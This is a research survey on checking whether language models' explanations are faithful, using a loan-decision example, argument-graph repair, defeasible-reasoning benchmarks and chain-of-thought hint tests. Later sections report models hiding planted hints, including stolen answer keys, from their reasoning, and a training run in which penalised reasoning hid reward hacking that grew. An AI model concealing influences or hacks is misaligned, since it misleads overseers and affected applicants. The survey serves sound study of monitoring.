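### ARGUS and the cost of a repair

*ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) represents a model's self-explanation as a Dung framework and tests whether a target argument, such as the one for the model's answer, is acceptable under grounded or preferred semantics. If new or uncertain evidence changes the result, ARGUS looks for the lowest-weight set of edits that restores the target argument's desired status.

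In the loan example, suppose the graph has Payments attacking Income, with Payments as the target. When the bank's fault comes to light, it adds an argument that attacks Payments, which is then no longer acceptable. An edit could either delete the new attack or add the argument that the bank gave notice. Both edits make the rejection acceptable again, and the method chooses whichever counts as the smaller change.

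Either repair is good only if it matches the facts. If the bank never gave notice, adding the argument that it did invents a fact, and deleting the attack ignores a real one. The honest response may be to change the verdict, which here means making Income, already acceptable without any edits, the target. The result therefore depends heavily on who sets the desired status and the penalty for each edit. Deleting an attack that rests on verified evidence should carry a very high penalty or be forbidden.

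In earlier work on repairing argument graphs, Baumann and Ulbricht studied graphs that have no stable extension and looked for minimal sets of arguments to ignore so that one exists. Xiao and Li's theoretical contribution is to connect repair with the AGM postulates, a standard list of conditions for changing one's beliefs rationally. They prove that their repair operator satisfies an adapted version of these conditions and that the adapted conditions characterise it.

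How hard it is to find a repair depends on the definition of acceptability:

- Under grounded semantics, the decision problem is in P, so the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the graph.
- Under preferred and stable semantics, it is NP-complete. No known method is fast in every case.
- Under skeptical stable semantics, where the target must belong to every stable extension, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This is believed to be harder still, because even checking a proposed repair means ruling out every extension that lacks the target.

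This also favours grounded semantics, at least for long explanations. For larger graphs, Xiao and Li offer an approximation based on each argument's neighbourhood, and an encoding for answer set programming, a kind of logic programming suited to such searches.

ARGUS was tested on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and FEVER, which requires judging whether evidence supports a claim. It scored 10.3% higher on faithfulness and 14.5% higher on contestability than the strongest argumentation baseline, and it needed fewer edits than any other method that can make repairs. These are relative gains, so a 10.3% improvement on a score of 0.60 would bring it to about 0.66.

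*ARGUS* states in its abstract that explanations are often unfaithful to a model's actual reasoning, but the abstract doesn't define the faithfulness score, so the 10.3% is not evidence that the repaired explanations describe that reasoning better. There is also reason to doubt that repair could do this. If the bank's fault comes to light after the assistant has rejected the application, an explanation revised to include the fault cites something the assistant never considered. The revision may improve support while making the explanation a less accurate record of the assistant's reasoning.

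*Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a system that responds to changed evidence by withdrawing conclusions instead of restoring them. A language model sorts each statement in a conversation into one or more of eight operations, and a program records which claims depend on which. When someone retracts a premise, the program follows these links and withdraws every claim that depended on it, which takes time proportional to the number of arguments and links. Withdrawing conclusions seems the safer default for auditing, because it leaves someone else to decide on a new verdict.

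### Asking a model whether its reasons suffice

In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2026) check whether a model's reasons support its answer by asking the model instead of using a solver. They first ask whether a text is toxic and why. Then they show the model its own reasons and ask whether any more are needed. Finally, if the model called the text toxic, they show it each reason separately and ask whether that reason is enough. If it called the text non-toxic, they remove one reason at a time and ask whether anything is missing.

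They score the answers on six metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of support | How confident the reasons are and how closely they relate to the text | High |
| Diversity in support | How much the reasons differ from one another | High |
| Unused internal information | How much the model adds when asked for more reasons from the text | Low |
| Unused external information | The same for outside knowledge | Low |
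| Reason sufficiency | How firmly the model accepts each reason as enough for "toxic" | High |
| Reason necessity | How firmly the model says that a removed reason was needed for "non-toxic" | High |

The confidence part comes from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, weighted toward the words that matter most to a sentence's meaning.

The team tested three Llama models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on five datasets. The models gave plausible explanations when simply asked for them. But when asked how their reasons related to one another and to the verdict, they often gave inconsistent or irrelevant answers, and they were generally poor at keeping to the reasons they had given.

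Some of this may come from the standard Mothilal and colleagues chose. They assume that any single reason for calling a text toxic is sufficient, because one violation is enough to cause harm. This is plausible for a death threat, but less so for a comment with three mildly contemptuous remarks that are toxic only in combination. A model would lose points for correctly classifying each of those remarks as insufficient on its own. The sufficiency metric therefore relies on an assumption about accrual, or how reasons combine. A bank that wanted to reuse it would have to check whether each of its own reasons is sufficient alone or only together with others.

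### Whether explanations cite evidence for or against

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared explanations with a simple outside model. He had DeepSeek-R1 classify and explain about 102,000 texts (film reviews, news items and short descriptions of things such as albums and companies). He also trained linear classifiers on the same tasks. These give every word a weight, which shows whether the word counts for or against a label. For each text, he then counted how many of the strongest words on each side appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation.

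DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones when its answer was right, and substantially more contradicting words when it was wrong. Patil calls this support-contra asymmetry, and it held for all three kinds of text and both types of classifier. An auditor might hope to use it to decide which answers to check more closely, starting with those whose explanations mention many contradicting words.

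The asymmetry may come partly from the method. In Patil's detailed description, the method scores words against the classifier's predicted label. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a film review negative, while DeepSeek-R1 labels it positive and cites the word "brilliant". That word supports DeepSeek-R1's answer, but it counts as contradicting evidence because it points away from the classifier's label. The asymmetry would then mostly reflect disagreement between the two models.

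Word counts also don't show how an explanation uses a word. A good justification often mentions the considerations against its verdict and explains why they don't change it, as the assistant does with the steady income. Patil's measure gives the same score to an explanation that answers a contrary consideration and one that relies on it by mistake. He states that he measures agreement with outside evidence, not faithfulness.

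### What a pass establishes

If the extraction is correct and the verdict belongs to the grounded extension, the explanation has support, given its facts, rules and ranking. Cakar and Kristensson think we should ask for this kind of check. They argue that nobody can observe the neural processes behind a person's decision, and that society manages by judging the arguments people give. This is reasonable when the question is whether to follow a recommendation. It doesn't help an applicant who suspects a bank of discrimination, because a good argument for refusing her may not be the bank's actual reason.

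The applicant's postcode swayed the loan assistant, but the assistant would still pass every step because its explanation doesn't mention the postcode, so the postcode never enters the graph. The result would be different if the assistant computed its answer from the graph, as the system in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) does, but it wrote its explanation separately. To find out whether the postcode affected the decision, someone has to change it and resubmit the application.

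## How well language models handle defeated reasons

Changing the applicant's postcode would show whether it influenced the loan assistant's decision, but not whether the assistant can follow its own reasons. Suppose the assistant writes that the missed payments don't count against the applicant because they were the bank's fault, and that a steady income favours approval, but then rejects the application. Each reason is well formed, but the decision doesn't follow from them. An assistant with this weakness would also be poor at checking other models' explanations, because a checker has to notice when one fact stops another from counting as a reason. Bąba and Chudziak's verifier showed signs of this problem when it mistook premises that block an argument for premises that support it.

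Researchers have tested models on defeasible reasoning since at least 2020. In δ-NLI (2020), models judge whether new evidence strengthens or weakens an inference. LogicNMR (2022) uses explicit default rules and changing facts, and BoardgameQA (2023) uses conflicting information from higher- and lower-ranked sources. Belief-R (2024) tests whether models withdraw earlier conclusions, and DEFREASING (2025) tests whether they can tell which properties a thing inherits from its category.

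Some of these tests are now too easy to be informative. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) report in *ArgGYM* that Qwen3.5-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters, scores 92.8% on BoardgameQA and 94.1% on LogicNMR. The model still struggles with Belief-R because it almost never revises an earlier conclusion when new evidence means it should.

### Twelve tasks with computed answers

ArgGYM, Deveci and colleagues' benchmark, consists of 1,440 problems in ASPIC+, the system of premises, rules and attacks used in the loan example above. A program computes the correct answers. A second, separately written program recomputed the status of every claim in 11,400 sets of arguments and got the same results each time. Most claims are meaningless codes such as "ls2", so a model can't use background knowledge about penguins or loans to answer.

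In six of the benchmark's twelve tasks, the model analyses a set of arguments. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of two models got completely right at high reasoning effort.

| Analysis task | Equivalent in the loan case | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a description into rules | Formalise the bank's policy | 99.2 | 67.5 |
| List the steps that support a claim | Show how rejection follows | 85.8 | 60.0 |
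| Diagnose why a claim fails | Explain why approval doesn't follow | 57.5 | 50.8 |
| Give the status of each claim | Say which conclusions stand | 61.7 | 34.2 |
| Do the same under other definitions of acceptability | Use preferred or stable extensions | 98.3 | 15.8 |
| Predict the effect of an update | Add the bank's fault | 86.7 | 46.7 |

In the other six tasks, the model must change the arguments to produce a required result, such as defeating a claim or rescuing one. The program applies the change and recalculates the result, so a model can succeed with a solution nobody anticipated if it is at most twice as long as the shortest one on record.

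Across all twelve tasks, the rate of complete success ranged from zero for the smallest Qwen model to 82.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came second with 62.9%. Deveci and colleagues tested no Claude models and none of OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so the strongest current models may well do better. Scores have risen quickly within the Gemini family, where the older Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 34.5% at best.

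Diagnosis is the task closest to checking a justification. The model has to find every point at which the support for a claim fails, name what defeats it there, and say whether the attack undermines, undercuts or rebuts. In one problem, the support fails at three points: an opposing premise undermines a premise, an undercutter disables a rule, and a stronger argument rebuts an intermediate conclusion. The undercutter is itself attacked, so the model must also explain why it survives. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 57.5% of diagnosis problems right whether its reasoning effort was low, medium or high, although more effort raised its overall score from 61.5% to 82.4%.

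Its near-perfect score on translation contrasts with the poor extraction results for essays and medical abstracts. ArgGYM's descriptions are easier to translate because they use sentence templates that make clear what is a premise, what is a rule and which of two rules is stronger. A bank could require its assistant to write justifications in a similarly restricted style. A solver could then work out what follows, much as a system called LLM-ASPIC+ uses a solver to resolve conflicts between arguments.

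### Nearly right answers

Models often get most of a problem right and still fail it. In the loan case with the bank's notice, a model might label three of the four arguments correctly (those about the notice, the fault and the missed payments) but wrongly accept the argument from income. It may then approve a loan that the bank should reject.

On ArgGYM's version of this task, Qwen3.5-27B had a partial score of 88.7 out of 100 but got only 35.8% of the problems completely right. On diagnosis, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a partial score of 93.6 and got 57.5% completely right. Formatting explains few of the failures. Deveci and colleagues examined 11,671 failed answers to the analysis tasks from 20 model configurations and found at least one wrong judgement in 82.6% of them. Only six answers were correct but in the wrong layout.

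The mistakes cluster in particular problems. Models would get even fewer problems completely right if errors on different claims were independent. Models were less accurate on claims that take many steps to derive and, in most configurations, on claims whose correct status is "undecided". Errors on undecided claims matter for lending because a bank may have no policy on whether missed payments outweigh income. Approval and rejection are then both undecided, and a model that picks one has in effect invented a ranking of the two reasons.

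### Two ways of ranking arguments

In the earlier example of inferring income from payslips, comparing arguments by their last rules (last-link) gave the opposite verdict to comparing them by their weakest parts (weakest-link).

Most models did better under last-link than under weakest-link. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.9% under last-link and 71.8% under weakest-link, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 50.1% and 28.5%. One plausible explanation is that weakest-link requires the model to check every step of both arguments, while last-link usually lets it ignore the early steps.

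However, the two sets of problems differed in other ways. Deveci and colleagues therefore took 60 weakest-link problems and gave them to Qwen3.5-4B again under last-link, which raised its success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%. Switching 60 other problems from last-link to weakest-link lowered it from 23.3% to 20.0%, which could be chance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also went against the trend on diagnosis, with 73.3% under weakest-link and 28.3% under last-link. A bank should therefore test its model under the rule it actually uses, since a good score under one rule does little to predict the score under the other.

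### Training on the solver's verdicts

Because a program can mark the answers, it can also supply rewards for training. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B this way on newly generated problems. Its rate of complete success on 1,440 unseen problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. On problems from the three most complex levels, which it had not trained on, the rate rose from 6.2% to 38.4%.

Most of the gain came from constructing arguments, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On the analysis tasks it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%, even though four of those six tasks gave partial credit during training. This is worrying for anyone who wants to check justifications, because a model that has learned to build winning arguments but not to tell why an argument fails might become better at defending a verdict than at noticing that it is wrong.

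The training helped little on other benchmarks. Scores rose by 1.1 points on BoardgameQA, 1.4 on LogicNMR and 2.0 on δ-NLI, and did not change on DEFREASING or Belief-R. On LogicBench, a broader test of logical inference, the model got worse at questions about defeasible reasoning, and its score on those about priority fell by 6.3 points. This was one training run on one small model, so a larger model or a different reward might give a better result.

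### Changing an answer already given

ArgGYM presents the arguments all at once. In the loan case, though, the bank's fault emerges after the rejection, so the assistant has to take back an answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this with conversations that reveal one fact at a time.

A conversation might begin with an invented object, a Kitylu, that is red, and a rule that red objects are generally cubic. An update might then make the Kitylu an exception to the rule. After each update, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" when asked whether the information supports a hypothesis, such as that the Kitylu is cubic. In the conversations about default rules, it also labels the update as strengthening the hypothesis, weakening it or having no effect. Other conversations concern inheritance, where a thing has the usual properties of its category unless something blocks them.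 A program based on a 1990 theory by Horty, Thomason and Touretzky computes the correct answer at each turn.

Sadhu and colleagues wanted to know whether models show confirmation bias, the human tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. They looked at turns where the model's previous answer was "yes" and compared its accuracy on two kinds of update:

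BiasGap = Acc(C1) − Acc(C2)

On default rules, GPT-5.1 was 97.0% accurate on updates that strengthen the hypothesis and 3.5% accurate on updates that weaken it, a gap of 93.5 percentage points. The gap was 54.8 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 8.8 for Gemma-4-31B. All nine models showed a statistically significant gap on at least one type of reasoning.

"Confirmation bias" may be too specific a name for this. A model that always repeated its previous answer would score 100% on C1 and 0% on C2. The formula also leaves out cases where the model has answered "no" and new evidence should change its answer to "yes". It therefore can't distinguish a preference for confirming evidence from a reluctance to change any answer, though either would harm a rejected applicant.

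The wording of the instructions may also explain some of the gap. The inheritance instructions call for "no" when something blocks the property, but the default-rule instructions don't specify whether a blocked rule calls for "no" or "unknown", and the benchmark counts "no" as correct. In Horty's theory of reasons, blocking a rule leaves no conclusion either way, so a careful model might answer "unknown". GPT-5-mini scored 99.7% on weakening updates about inheritance but only 20.3% on those about default rules. The wording can't explain all of the gap, because GPT-5.1 often kept its original answer when it should have changed it. Among the default-rule hypotheses whose correct answer had changed by the end, it finished with its initial, now wrong, answer 43% of the time.

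### Recognising that evidence weakens a conclusion

Several models correctly said that an update weakened the hypothesis but failed to change their answer about the hypothesis. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of weakening updates correctly, but its accuracy on the hypothesis was only 20.3%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Sadhu and colleagues call this pattern "know-but-don't-output". An assistant explaining a loan decision this way would write "the bank's fault weakens the case for rejection" and still reject the application. Someone reading only the reasons would think it had taken the fault into account.

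Sadhu and colleagues then reversed the order of the questions for six of the models, which had to describe the effect of an update before answering about the hypothesis. Accuracy at recognising weakening evidence fell from 97.0% to 26.4% for Gemma-4-31B and from 80.3% to 41.4% for Qwen3-32B. Much of these two models' apparent ability to recognise weakening evidence therefore depended on answering the other question first. GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, the two clearest examples of the pattern, were not among the six, so they may really have recognised the effect beforehand. The bias gap persisted after the reversal and grew for five of the six models.

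If a bank clerk asks the assistant for its verdict first and the effect of each fact afterwards, the answers about effects may therefore look better than if the clerk had asked for them first. The clerk should ask in both orders and treat any disagreement between the two sets of answers as a warning.

Reasoning before answering can help a model a great deal. Qwen3-32B's gap on default rules fell from 67.0 points to 0.8 with its extended thinking mode on. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before answering, had a gap of 66.8 points. Sadhu and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models, and the newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-5.1, so their results are weak evidence about the best models available now.

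Models can also change their answers in response to facts that should make no difference. On the easier problems about branching categories, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of irrelevant updates, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's low rate may partly reflect its tendency to keep its original answer, which is a reason to test models on relevant and irrelevant facts together.

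### How far an exception should reach

Models do much better on another benchmark, at least at first sight. Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, build small theories from the Gene Ontology, a curated database of biological knowledge. The model has to supply a missing fact or rule, or add an exception that withdraws a mistaken prediction without losing any others. They tested six models on 336 problems with two styles of prompt. Two of the six solved every problem in both styles. The other four failed 1,054 times in total, but 652 of those answers broke the format rules and 366 ran into the length limit. Only 36 were properly formed answers that didn't solve the problem.

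The perfect scores mean less than they seem to, because simple programs also solve all 336 problems. When a penguin contradicts the rule that birds fly, a program can pass by making an exception for that one penguin, but it would still conclude that the next penguin flies. A loan assistant could similarly ignore the missed payments on one application. The applicant would get her loan, but the assistant would still reject everyone else whose payments the same fault had disrupted. If it ignored missed payments for everyone, it would approve people it had good reason to refuse.

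Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter test that would catch both mistakes. Let E(D⁻) be the set of conclusions before the model adds an exception, and E(Dₕ) the set afterwards. The exception passes if

E(D⁻) \ E(Dₕ) = W

where the left-hand side is the set of conclusions that disappear and W is the set that ought to. In the existing test, W contains only the prediction about the observed case. In the stricter one, it also contains predictions about other cases that the exception should cover, and the model doesn't get to see which those are. Cooper and colleagues are still building the problems for this test. For the bank, W would contain every rejection that depends on payments missed through its own fault, and no others.

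## What tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness have found

Even if a model handles every exception correctly, its explanation may omit a factor that influenced its decision, such as an applicant's postcode. Testers look for such omissions by adding information to the prompt and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. They also edit the chain of thought to see whether the answer changes.

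### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues began this work in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used planted hints to test reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a chain's length doesn't show that it is complete.

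Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used 498 multiple-choice exam questions and worked like this:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

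The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases that pass step 4. In the loan example, the hint could be a note saying that the branch manager expects a rejection.

Some of Young's hints cited a Stanford professor's opinion or told the model that it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Others claimed to reveal the correct answer, through the question's metadata, an automated grader's key or unauthorised access to the answer database. (Another version moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It swayed only 186 answers, and the main results leave it out.)

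The models followed a written hint 10,276 times and acknowledged it in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, which each have 32 billion parameters, acknowledged the hint in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases, respectively.

Models acknowledged some kinds of hint far more often than others. They acknowledged the supposed earlier answer in 35.5% of cases, the professor in 53.9% and the stolen answer key in 79.4%. Young attributes this to models concealing social pressure more than rule-breaking. The wording may also have contributed, because the stolen-key hint included an explicit instruction to use the information.

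All these hints were misleading, so the rates could overstate how often models acknowledge hints in ordinary cases. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A loan assistant that has learned to treat postcodes as a useful clue may likewise rarely acknowledge using them.

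A faithfulness rate also doesn't show how often a model follows hints, so a model with a higher rate can still leave more hints unacknowledged. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3%, far better than Seed-1.6-Flash, but it followed 1,308 hints and left about 415 of them unacknowledged. Seed-1.6-Flash followed 612 and left about 369 unacknowledged.

Another weakness is that a model could score 100% by mentioning every hint, whether or not it mattered. Siegel and colleagues point out that an explanation that repeats the entire input would pass the original word-insertion test. They instead measure a correlation:

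Faithfulness = corr(M, I)

Here I is 1 if the inserted word changed the model's prediction and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the explanation contains the word and 0 otherwise. A model now scores well only if it mentions words that change its prediction more often than words that don't. Across 62 models, larger ones scored higher on this measure, unlike in Young's study. The two results may not conflict, because random adjectives and adverbs are very different from a professor's opinion.

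### What counts as an acknowledgement

Someone has to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint, and the decision changes the results. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young 2026) applies three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search gave a rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases that the search missed raised it to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case alone, gave 69.7%. (The keyword rates published for the separate hints average about 82%, so the 74.4% may contain an error.)

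The disagreement is concentrated in two kinds of hint:

| Hint | Cases | Keywords plus panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| Supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Automated grader's key | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Stolen answer key | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |

On the professor's opinion, the two classifiers gave the same verdict in 56.5% of cases. That is barely better than chance, as Cohen's kappa shows. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

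κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A κ of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than chance would produce. Nearly all the disagreements ran in one direction. In 883 of these cases only the keyword-and-panel method found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Claude did.

The classifiers applied different standards. Suppose a model writes in its chain of thought that the professor favours B, then works through the physics and arrives at B. A keyword search counts this as acknowledging the hint. Claude was instructed to judge whether the chain depended on the hint, and here the stated argument for B rests only on the physics. Since the model chose another answer when the prompt didn't include the professor's opinion, the physics is probably a rationalisation. Claude's standard is therefore closer to what an auditor needs. But Young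 had no human labels to compare with Claude's judgements, so nobody knows how often Claude applied the standard correctly.

Even the ranking of models depends on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the keyword-and-panel method and seventh with Claude as the classifier, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% and 74.8% under these two methods. Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but they used subtler hints and possibly an older version of the model. Anyone comparing rates should use only figures from the same study and classifier.

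### Acknowledged in the thinking, missing from the answer

Reasoning models write out their thinking before giving the answer that a user normally sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. The hint was mentioned only in the thinking in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. If the bank's assistant behaves like this, the applicant won't find the postcode in her letter, even though the bank may be able to find it in its logs.

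The 55.4% is uncertain because the keywords include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could appear by chance in thinking that runs to thousands of words. Young worries more about the opposite error, where a model refers to the hint in other words and the search misses it.

Some answers may also have been too short to mention any reasons. In the most extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, hint keywords appeared in 93.0% of the model's thinking and in none of its 819 answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found that the same model answered a different set of medical questions with a single letter 62% of the time. A bare "B" leaves out every reason, so it isn't good evidence that the model is suppressing one. Counting the answers that give some reasons but omit the hint would be more informative.

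### Editing the chain of thought

Hint tests look for causes that are missing from the chain of thought. They can't show whether the reasons that do appear had any effect. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues tested this in Claude models by interfering with the reasoning itself. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, lists four of their tests:

- **Early answering.** Ask for the answer without the reasoning. If it stays the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
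- **Adding mistakes.** Put an error into the reasoning. The answer should change if the model relies on that step.
- **Paraphrasing.** Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- **Filler.** Replace the reasoning with meaningless text. If the answer survives, the model didn't need the content.

Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of the reasoning varied widely from task to task.

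Early answering is a severe test for easy problems. A model that can find the perimeter of a small triangle without writing anything down will give the same answer with or without its written steps, even if those steps describe its calculation correctly. The scores can also be erratic. In Mehta's experiment on 100 school maths problems, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.27 to 0.89 when the number of chains sampled per problem went from one to five. The test scores each chain separately, so sampling more chains shouldn't have changed the score much.

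Basu and Chakraborty work at a finer scale. They delete one sentence of the reasoning at a time and record how often the answer changes, which they call necessity. They also show the model each sentence alone and record how often it gives the original answer, which they call sufficiency. Their overall score is

SLRC = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

A score near 1 means the model needs nearly every step and no step is enough alone. When judging whether short film reviews were positive or negative, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, for a score of 0.87. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% and a score of zero, and Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like this decorative.

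That conclusion doesn't follow, because several reasons can each be enough for a decision. One of the reviews reads "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 makes the same complaint in several ways in its reasoning, so deleting any one sentence still leaves the complaint in the others. Similarly, if a loan applicant has no income, a recent bankruptcy and ten missed payments, an honest explanation will list all three, and deleting any one of them won't change the rejection.

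Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, necessity can be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes to judge one review. That conclusion gets the inequality backwards, because a necessity of 0.1% implies that k is at most 1,000, which is compatible with k = 2. Two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, since deleting a step from one leaves the other intact. So high necessity is good evidence that a model uses its steps, but low necessity shows little until someone has deleted groups of steps together.

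Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, insert reasoning instead of deleting it. They start the model's thinking with a plausible but flawed argument for a different answer, then let the model continue. To pass, the model has to meet two conditions:

- **Consistency.** Its reasoning and answer must take the same position, unless it says explicitly what was wrong with the earlier reasoning. This applies both with and without the planted argument.
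- **Influence.** The planted argument must change the position of either its reasoning or its answer.

Twelve open-weight models failed in 49.7% of cases across 7,186 problems. Most failures were inconsistencies after a planted, flawed argument. A typical example is a silent correction, in which the model follows the flawed argument and then gives its original answer without explaining why. The pass rate was 70.2% on legal questions, but 28.1% on mathematics and 24.2% on programming.

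Under the influence condition, a model fails if it immediately refutes the planted argument and keeps its original answer, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed position. But people would want a loan assistant to respond this way when somebody tries to mislead it, so the 49.7% includes some good behaviour as well as bad.

### How training changes the results

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the final answer and the model learns to produce answers that score well. Basu and Chakraborty cite *RFEval* as showing that this lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. What Han and colleagues found is narrower. They compared versions of two models with about 7 billion parameters each:

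| Training | MiMo-7B (% passing) | Olmo-3-7B (% passing) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Reinforcement learning alone made almost no difference to MiMo-7B's score. The large drops appeared only when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. Han and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning rewards a coherent chain of thought, while reinforcement learning mostly rewards correct answers and the right format. Their explanation is plausible, but a model that got better at refuting bad arguments would also lose points on this test.

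Basu and Chakraborty themselves reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learning is what makes a model use its steps. Their best evidence is that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 depend on individual steps far more than GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 do. But their argument is partly circular, because Grok-4's developer hasn't disclosed how its reasoning mode was trained, and they count it as untrained by reinforcement learning because of how it behaves. And GPT-OSS-120B, which Young lists as trained with reinforcement learning, had a necessity of 0.3% on film reviews. I expect the details of the reward to matter more than whether reinforcement learning was used.

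*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) proposes adding rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and that someone can check, and reports improvements in both. But rewarding consistency directly can backfire. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, reports that training collapsed onto shortcuts when the reward required both a correct answer and a chain of thought that agreed with it.

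Penalising what a model writes can be worse than not rewarding it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Over a small training run that was not part of any production model, hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

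In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the other run. Someone who read only the reasoning from that run would have thought the problem was shrinking. A bank that penalised its assistant for writing about postcodes could easily make the same mistake.

Other kinds of training can also make the reasoning less useful to a reader. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds this effect when rewards don't match what the developers want. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

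### Whether an unfaithful chain is still worth reading

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not in itself an explanation, because it can be convincing and still leave out what caused the answer. Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that the reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. Young's keyword counts give this view some support, since models mentioned the hint in their thinking in about 88% of cases but in their answers in only 33%.

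Basu and Chakraborty offer further support, but it is doubtful. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of their maths problems with a chain of thought and 2% without one, although deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1% of the time. These results suggest that the chain as a whole was essential. However, the same model scored 3% without a chain when it only had to label reviews positive or negative, where guessing would score about 50%. Without a chain, it was probably failing to give a readable answer, even though Basu and Chakraborty tried several prompt formats to rule this out.

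Much of the dispute depends on what the reader wants to do. Suppose postcodes sway the assistant and it mentions them in 30% of the affected cases. A monitor that reads ten such cases has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97% chance of seeing at least one mention, which is enough to start an investigation, so METR's position is reasonable for the monitor. An affected applicant who reads only her own explanation has a 30% chance of seeing a mention, so Barez and colleagues are right about the applicant.

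The 97% figure depends on the omissions being independent, and they may not be. In the pair of loan applications that Arcuschin and colleagues describe, neither chain of thought cited religion as a factor. If an assistant never mentions a particular influence, reading many of its chains of thought is no more likely to reveal that influence than reading one.

### Whether the stated weighing was the real one

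Suppose no postcode is involved, and the assistant writes that the missed payments outweigh the steady income. It may have weighed the two, or it may reject everyone with two missed payments, whatever they earn, and mention the income only because such explanations usually do. In the second case, the missed payments did cause the rejection, but the explanation describes a comparison the assistant never made.

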